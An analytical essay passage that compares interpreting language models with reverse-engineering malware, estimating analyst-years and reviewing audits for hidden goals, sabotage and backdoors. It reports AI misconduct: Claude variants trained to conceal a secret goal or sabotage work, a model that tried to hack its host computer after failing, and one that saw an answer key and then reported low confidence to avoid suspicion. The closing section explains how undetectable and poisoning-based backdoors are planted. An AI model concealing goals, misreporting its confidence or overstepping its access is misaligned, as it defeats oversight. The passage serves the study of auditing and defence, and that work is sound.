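In 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that skips the list of features. One language model turns an activation into text, and another uses the text to approximate the activation. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, trained researchers had to interpret the output of earlier tools carefully, whereas anyone can read the new descriptions. The descriptions should save time, but they can be wrong, so somebody still has to check whether the model uses the information they mention.

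### Looking for a hidden flaw

The closest equivalent to a malware investigation is an auditing game, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025, using a variant of Claude with a secret goal. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a model's answers during training. The Claude variant had learned to do whatever it believed reward models were biased in favour of, and it tended not to disclose this when asked.

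Three of the four teams found the model's goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports this result but not the teams' hours, so we can't use it to estimate analyst-months. Anthropic's 2025 summary of its circuit-tracing work reports that the same model had internal features for appeasing the biases. Reading a model's internals can therefore reveal such a goal, but this doesn't show how much each team relied on them.

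People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly, starting each time without knowing the answer. An agent could talk to the model, inspect its features and search its training data. In one run, an agent inferred from the features that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation.

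Single agents found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. They tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Both the features and the training-data search were important for finding the goal. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

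Sheshadri and colleagues tested agents on a wider range of flaws. They trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They implanted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained each model not to confess, using either a more effective or a less effective method. These combinations produced 56 models.

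The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent asks questions | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | Changes activations to make the model more candid | 22.3% |
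| Automated prefilling | A helper model writes the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Automated user messages | The model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | The model continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models that had the more effective training against confession. No tool helped much with the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and also had that training. The average success rate for this group across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

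This seems to contradict the earlier game, in which the internals were key, possibly because the earlier agent could also search the training data and the two studies used different models, flaws and tools. In another game from 2025, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and conversation was not enough to identify them. The best method probably depends on the flaw and on how the model acquired it.

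The agents sometimes had the right evidence and misread it. One of the models cheated on programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the known tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats used in programming competitions, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Symantec's analysts had the same difficulty with the number 9500h in Stuxnet.

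A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better, but implanted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. Brief training on a narrow subject changes only a small part of a model's internals and leaves readable traces, while a flaw that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out.

### Two hours for five models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report one of the few auditing results that include a figure for human time, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which would sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. One researcher, who did not know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to classify the models and got all five right.

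Reading every transcript in two hours would have left less than four seconds for each, so the researcher looked at those the agent had scored as most worrying. This brief review was decisive, because the agent's own report and average scores clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor problems.

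The two hours don't include the work of building the agent, and the auditor does this job for Anthropic's real releases. The task was also easier than finding a concealed flaw, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and some stated their intentions outright. The auditor only had to decide whether each model was a saboteur, and did so from its behaviour, without explaining its parameters.

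### What the hours leave out

| Work | Model | Human effort | Understanding reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | A few hours per short prompt; about a quarter gave satisfying insight | Part of the mechanism behind one output |
| Sparse models (Gao and colleagues) | Up to tens of millions of nonzero parameters | About one researcher-day per circuit | Nearly the whole mechanism of one simple task |
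| Hidden goal (Marks and colleagues) | Variant of Claude, size unpublished | Four teams | Purpose, found by three teams |
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 70 billion parameters | None during an investigation | The hidden behaviour, in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone |
| Sabotage audit (Treutlein and colleagues) | Variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, size unpublished | One person, two hours for five models | Recognition of the saboteurs |

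The hours in the table were worked by people who already had working tools. Lindsey and colleagues' paper has 27 authors, and their total hours are unpublished. If each had spent just one month on it, the project would have taken 27 analyst-months, 50% more than the working figure for Stuxnet. Much of that work went into methods that other researchers can reuse, just as Symantec's analysts could use an existing disassembler.

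The researchers also chose most of the cases because they expected to succeed. Gao and colleagues picked circuits that looked simple, and Lindsey and colleagues published the prompts that had taught them something. Analysts of Stuxnet and Flame had to study whatever the attackers had written. An investigator examining a suspect model likewise could not replace a difficult behaviour with an easier one.

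## What do the malware cases imply for billions of parameters?

If parameters took as long to read per byte as Stuxnet did, even a small language model would take far too long to read in full. Stuxnet's 500 kilobytes took about 18 analyst-months. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 14 gigabytes, which is 28,000 times the size of Stuxnet. At that rate, reading it would take about 42,000 analyst-years, and reading a model with a trillion parameters would take about 6 million.

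Assuming an analyst costs an employer $150,000 a year, the work would cost $6.3 billion for the smaller model and $900 billion for the larger one. Such specialists may well cost more.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate like this. Researchers have compared networks with compiled programs since at least 2022, but none of the writers discussed below uses the hours analysts spent on malware.

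The figure for Stuxnet is uncertain. Geoff Chappell, a software analyst, said in October 2010 that many security companies had each apparently spent man-months on the worm. Counting all of them would raise the total, but someone planning to read a neural network wouldn't need several firms to produce the same findings.

### How far the answer moves

Taking the rate from other malware changes the answer by a factor of about 200.

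| Source of the rate | 7 billion parameters | Cost | A trillion parameters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 42,000 analyst-years | $6.3 billion | 6 million analyst-years | $900 billion |
| Flame, main module only | 26,000 | $3.9 billion | 3.7 million | $560 billion |
| Fast16, without AI | 2,600 | $390 million | 370,000 | $56 billion |
| Flame, everything installed | 1,200 | $175 million | 170,000 | $25 billion |
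| Fast16, with AI | About 200 | $30 million | About 30,000 | $4.5 billion |

The last row is optimistic because the fast16 estimate of 8 to 10 hours is for a problem that an expert had already solved.

Bytes are also a doubtful measure of the work involved. Developers often round parameters to half a byte each to save memory, and the model usually works nearly as well afterwards. Rounding would cut the first estimate from 42,000 analyst-years to 10,500, even though there would be about as much behaviour to explain. Treating each parameter as an instruction raises the estimate instead. At four bytes per instruction, Stuxnet has at most 125,000 instructions, so 7 billion parameters equal 56,000 Stuxnets, or 84,000 analyst-years.

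Counting the concepts a network represents, and having a language model label them, may make more sense. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. At an assumed tenth of a cent per label, a billion labels would cost $1 million, about one six-thousandth of the $6.3 billion. At a hundred times that price, they would still cost only $100 million.

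Somebody would still have to check the labels. At one minute per label, checking them all would take one person about 8,700 years and cost $1.3 billion. Checking one label in a thousand would cost $1.3 million and give a good estimate of how many are wrong, but it would not show which of the unchecked labels are wrong.

Researchers would also have to explain the circuits, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions of them. Gao and colleagues needed about one researcher-day for each simple circuit in networks they had trained to be readable. At that rate, a million circuits would take about 4,200 researcher-years and cost $625 million. Reading a 7-billion-parameter model can therefore cost a million dollars or several billion, depending mostly on how much of the work a person has to do or check.

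### What makes a network easier to read than malware

A language model is easier to study in one respect, because it is a stack of layers with nearly the same layout, and a researcher has to learn that layout only once. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the parameters to a compiled binary and the layout, or architecture, to the processor that runs it. Symantec's analysts had to learn about an unfamiliar kind of industrial computer before they could understand Stuxnet's payload, whereas developers of open models usually publish the architecture. But the parameters differ in every layer, so the repetition saves less work than Flame's analysts could save by skipping most of its library code.

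Researchers also have everything they need to run the network. They can record every activation, change one and run the network again within seconds. Langner's team had to connect Siemens controllers to an infected PC and imitate a plant they had never seen. The function that would have explained Stuxnet's disabled attack was missing from their file.

Experiments that take little effort can correct a plausible mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's overview from 2026, gives an example. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes responded to failure by trying to hack the computer it was running on. Researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, although it might have seemed an obvious remedy. The features had apparently been helping the model recognise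 actions to avoid.

One commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), who had worked in neuroscience, doubted that access and easy experiments would be enough. The commenter wrote that many interpretability researchers seem to assume neuroscience would be solved if scientists could record and change every neuron at will, but thought the same basic problems would remain. The commenter also thought interpretability had more to learn from neuroscience's failures than from its successes. The warning is fair but hard to test, because no neuroscientist has had that kind of access to a human brain.

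Many features are also easier to interpret than values in malware code because they correspond to things people already know about. Anyone can recognise a feature for Texas, whereas the value 9500h in Stuxnet meant nothing to Symantec's analysts until they saw a list of device numbers. This advantage is smaller for features that match no familiar concept.

Analysts save the most effort by asking a narrow question. In the circuit-tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of 30 million features were active per token. A 20-token prompt therefore has about 4,700 active features, counting repeats, and software typically removes nine-tenths of them. That leaves the researcher with about 470, or less than 0.002 per cent of the full set. Defenders against Conficker likewise had less code to analyse when they needed only the routine that computed domain names.

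This works when someone already has an example of the behaviour to explain. Someone asking "Does this model ever sabotage its user's work?" has no such example. The model may sabotage work only in circumstances nobody has tried, and then the relevant features would be inactive in every recording. For questions like this, the estimates for a whole network are more relevant, even if the rates in them are wrong.

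### What makes it harder

The attackers organised their malware because they had to maintain it. Stuxnet's main library had 21 entry points for separate tasks, and Flame's logs identified its parts by name. Training a neural network doesn't require that kind of order. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that software developers go from a goal to source code to a binary, but training goes directly from a goal to parameters. He describes the aim of interpretability as turning those parameters into something like source code.

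Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more emphasis on this difference. In their 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, quoted by Lawfare, they call AI systems "grown, not crafted". In an online supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant. A malware analyst starts without that kind of knowledge but can hope to recover some of it, because the people who wrote the malware had it.

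Networks also lack documented libraries like the ones in Flame. Researchers might eventually build a catalogue of common features and circuits, but they would first have to agree on its contents. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model's features have reported different results, and features that once seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

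The vagueness is related to how networks store information. Olah compares a network's activations to a computer's memory. A reverse engineer has to work out which bytes form a single variable and what that variable means. This is usually possible because a byte tends to hold part of only one variable, both because programmers prefer that layout and because processors handle it more efficiently. But in a network, many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah thinks splitting the activations into parts that can be understood separately is arguably the central task, since a parameter has no meaning until researchers know what it connects.

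Finally, researchers have little to check an explanation of a neural network against. Soumenkov could compile a guess about Duqu and compare the resulting instructions with Duqu's one by one, and Langner could compare Stuxnet's table of 15 stages with a photograph of the plant. Language models are trained to predict the next token and, later, to produce answers that score well, but knowing this rules out very few explanations of how they do it. Researchers can measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation reproduces, but the results so far have been modest. Another commenter on Nanda's post estimated that the best explanations accounted for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of a model they were meant to explain.

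These difficulties don't translate into a multiplier on analyst effort. If a network has no clean division into parts, for instance, explaining it could take ten times as much effort, or there could be no explanation of the kind people want.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

Olah's case for reading parameters starts from the number of possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^94 different prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody could test more than a tiny share of them. A conventional program can also have too many possible inputs to test, but a programmer can understand how it will behave on untested ones by reading the code, which is much shorter than a list of every input and output. Parameters are also a finite description of a model's behaviour, so they could be used in the same way if people can learn to understand them.

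He acknowledges that the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but notes that operating systems are also very large and people can often understand them eventually. He concludes that reading a network will be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and that no simple recipe will work. The malware cases support the second part of this conclusion better than the first. Analysts often understand malware well enough for their purpose, but nobody has published a complete account of even the 20 megabytes of Flame.

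Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability altogether in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose parameters fill terabytes, to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, the model could probably be much smaller. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image showed a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

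However, it is unreasonably strict to require that an explanation of a network fit in a paragraph. Symantec's Stuxnet dossier was longer than that, and readers could look up the section they needed. People could use a long explanation of a network the same way, probably with software to search it.

Their argument about exceptions is better. A short explanation keeps the main patterns and drops the rare cases, where many risks arise. An account that covered 99 per cent of a model's behaviour could easily leave out the one situation in which it sabotages its user. Similarly, a summary of Stuxnet as a worm that spreads by USB stick would be accurate for almost every computer it infected, but would leave out its attack on centrifuges.

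They also cite two setbacks in interpretability research. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that carried out one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained the result less well. In March 2025, the company's interpretability team gave lower priority to one of the main methods for finding features, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

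Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study large-scale patterns of activity in neural networks, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule. Malware analysts make a similar choice when they run a sample in a sandbox instead of reading its code, and both approaches risk missing rare behaviour.

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including deception, attempts to gain power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's restrictions. This wouldn't require a complete reading of the network. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on having such a check-up within 5 to 10 years, but he worried that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

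Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron, so Amodei's comparison fits their approach better than his. They have a point about the comparison, but the two sides disagree more about method than about the goal, since both want a tool that finds dangerous tendencies without explaining every parameter. There is little evidence that such a tool is close. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the most successful tool didn't use the model's internals.

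### How much of the model is enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to being able to handle AI's most serious problems. They support more funding for it and years ago urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, but they think its successes are easy to overrate.

Their example is a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, a small version of Meta's Llama model answered 9.11. The researchers found that the most active parts of the network were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and in dates and verse numbers 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing the parts for dates and Bible verses produced the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded, but noted that fixing the same mistake in a five-line Python program would have been trivial. Malware analysts also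 work without the source code, but they could probably still find an error in the binary of a five-line program within an hour.

Their fractions can be converted into researcher-years by guessing how much work has been done so far. If interpretability researchers have put in about 1,000 researcher-years, reaching the goal would take between 50,000 and 5 million. This range is close to the 42,000 and 6 million analyst-years estimated from Stuxnet. The match means nothing, since the 1,000 is invented and progress may not be proportional to time spent, but it shows how little estimates like these can settle.

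Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more concerned with certainty than with size. Researchers may find evidence of deception inside a model, but ruling deception out is much harder. In a May 2025 post, he asks how much of a model they would have to understand to be sure, and suggests 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent. Understanding 99.9 per cent of a model with 7 billion parameters would still leave 7 million unexplained. Those take up 14 megabytes, the size of 28 copies of Stuxnet. In a model with a trillion parameters, the same 0.1 per cent would be the size of 4,000 copies.

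One commenter suggested that if researchers really understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get around this by building a new one from that part and leaving out the rest, including any circuit for deception. Someone else objected that current explanations aren't good enough for that. They copy exact numerical values from the original, and features may not mean quite what their labels suggest, so the rebuilt model could carry over what researchers wanted to exclude. Many harmless-looking rules might also combine into something harmful. Intezer's rebuilt programs raise a milder version of this problem, since a close copy can contain behaviour that nobody has understood.

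Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards to use together. In an interview with Robert Wiblin later in 2025, he said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy very capable systems. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk from that December, describes how his team turned from complete reverse engineering to work it can test on current models. One of his reasons was that a simple way of changing activations had worked better than complicated ones in Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet could tell it was being tested.

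By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, other researchers had also given up on finding a single technique and were using whatever helped with a particular question. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally came across the answer key during a test, then gave the correct answer but reported low confidence. A tool that turns activations into English described the model as avoiding high confidence because it would look suspicious. A malware analyst might call this a finding about purpose, and it was reached without explaining any parameters. But such tools tend to guess when they lack information, and they may miss forms of misbehaviour unlike those in their training.

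### Backdoors that reading may never find

All of these estimates assume that enough work would eventually explain everything, which isn't true of Gauss. Analysts could read how its Godel module made its key, but they did not have the two names it needed. A neural network can present a similar problem. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle, *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, with every weight of a network that outputs 0 for almost any input. The puzzle's makers weren't sure anyone could solve it.

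A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that changes the output when the input contains a certain trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a network can hide some backdoors so well that no efficient method will find them. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

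Their first method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a routine that treats one part of an application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's decision. The bank could test the model for years without producing a valid signature by chance. Even if the bank read the weights and found the routine, it could not construct an application that triggers it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. This assumption is unproven, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

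This is similar to Gauss, with two differences. Someone might be able to guess Godel's two names, but not a random signing key. The bank also doesn't need to know what the routine would do, because finding a signature check in a loan model would be reason enough to reject the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the routine from someone who reads the weights.

Their second method does hide the backdoor from someone who has every weight and all the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose decision is the sign of this sum:

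`w1·cos(2π(g1·x + b1)) + w2·cos(2π(g2·x + b2)) + ...`

Here x is the application, written as a list of numbers. Each g is a list of random numbers, and each b is a random shift. Training determines only the w values, which control how much each cosine counts. A positive total might mean the bank should approve the loan.

A dishonest company carries out this training correctly but chooses the g lists from a slightly different distribution, so that adding a secret list of numbers to any application moves the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5 and the cosine of 240 degrees is −0.5, so each term changes sign, and so does the total. For the bank, telling the altered lists from honest random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption that should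 withstand quantum computers on these problems. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version for another type of network with one hidden layer, which relies on a different unproved assumption.

"Undetectable" here means that, if the assumption holds, no method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size can distinguish the two kinds of network noticeably better than guessing. For a large enough network, more analysts or computers would therefore not help, just as they would not help someone trying every possible key to the Gauss payload.

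The result is much weaker evidence about language models, which have many layers and whose training adjusts nearly all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second method a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training, although backdoors of the signature type can. With the second method, but not the first, anyone who sees an application both before and after the company alters it can recover the secret list by subtracting one version from the other.

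Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies a more common attack, in which the attacker influences the model only through the labels on some training examples. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

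Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each with a secret key. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the key was a single position. The other key turned the rule into a hard cryptographic problem, and neither did better than chance.

This is reassuring only for a defender who already has inputs that set off the backdoor. Nobody studying Gauss has ever seen its payload run, and someone inspecting a suspect model may be in the same position. An attacker can also make triggers rare. Kaneko's result covers working out the rule but not detecting that one exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights, which Kaneko notes Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

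| What somebody has hidden | Can a person with the whole file tell that it is there? | Can that person work out the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss's encrypted payload | Yes | Only by guessing the two names |
| Signature backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Possibly | No, even after seeing it work |
| Random-number backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | No | Not from the weights, but one altered input reveals it |
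| Backdoor from poisoned labels (Kaneko) | Not covered by the result | Yes, with as many labelled examples as the attacker used |

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor by accident because, by Kaneko's argument, it can't learn rules that a defender couldn't learn from the same examples. The danger comes from a dishonest supplier or an employee who tampers with the training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several defences that don't require finding the backdoor. A customer could provide the random numbers for training and demand proof that the supplier used them, but this works only if the customer also knows which training procedure to ask for. Adding random noise to each input can also cancel a small trigger, unless the attacker has planned for that amount of noise.
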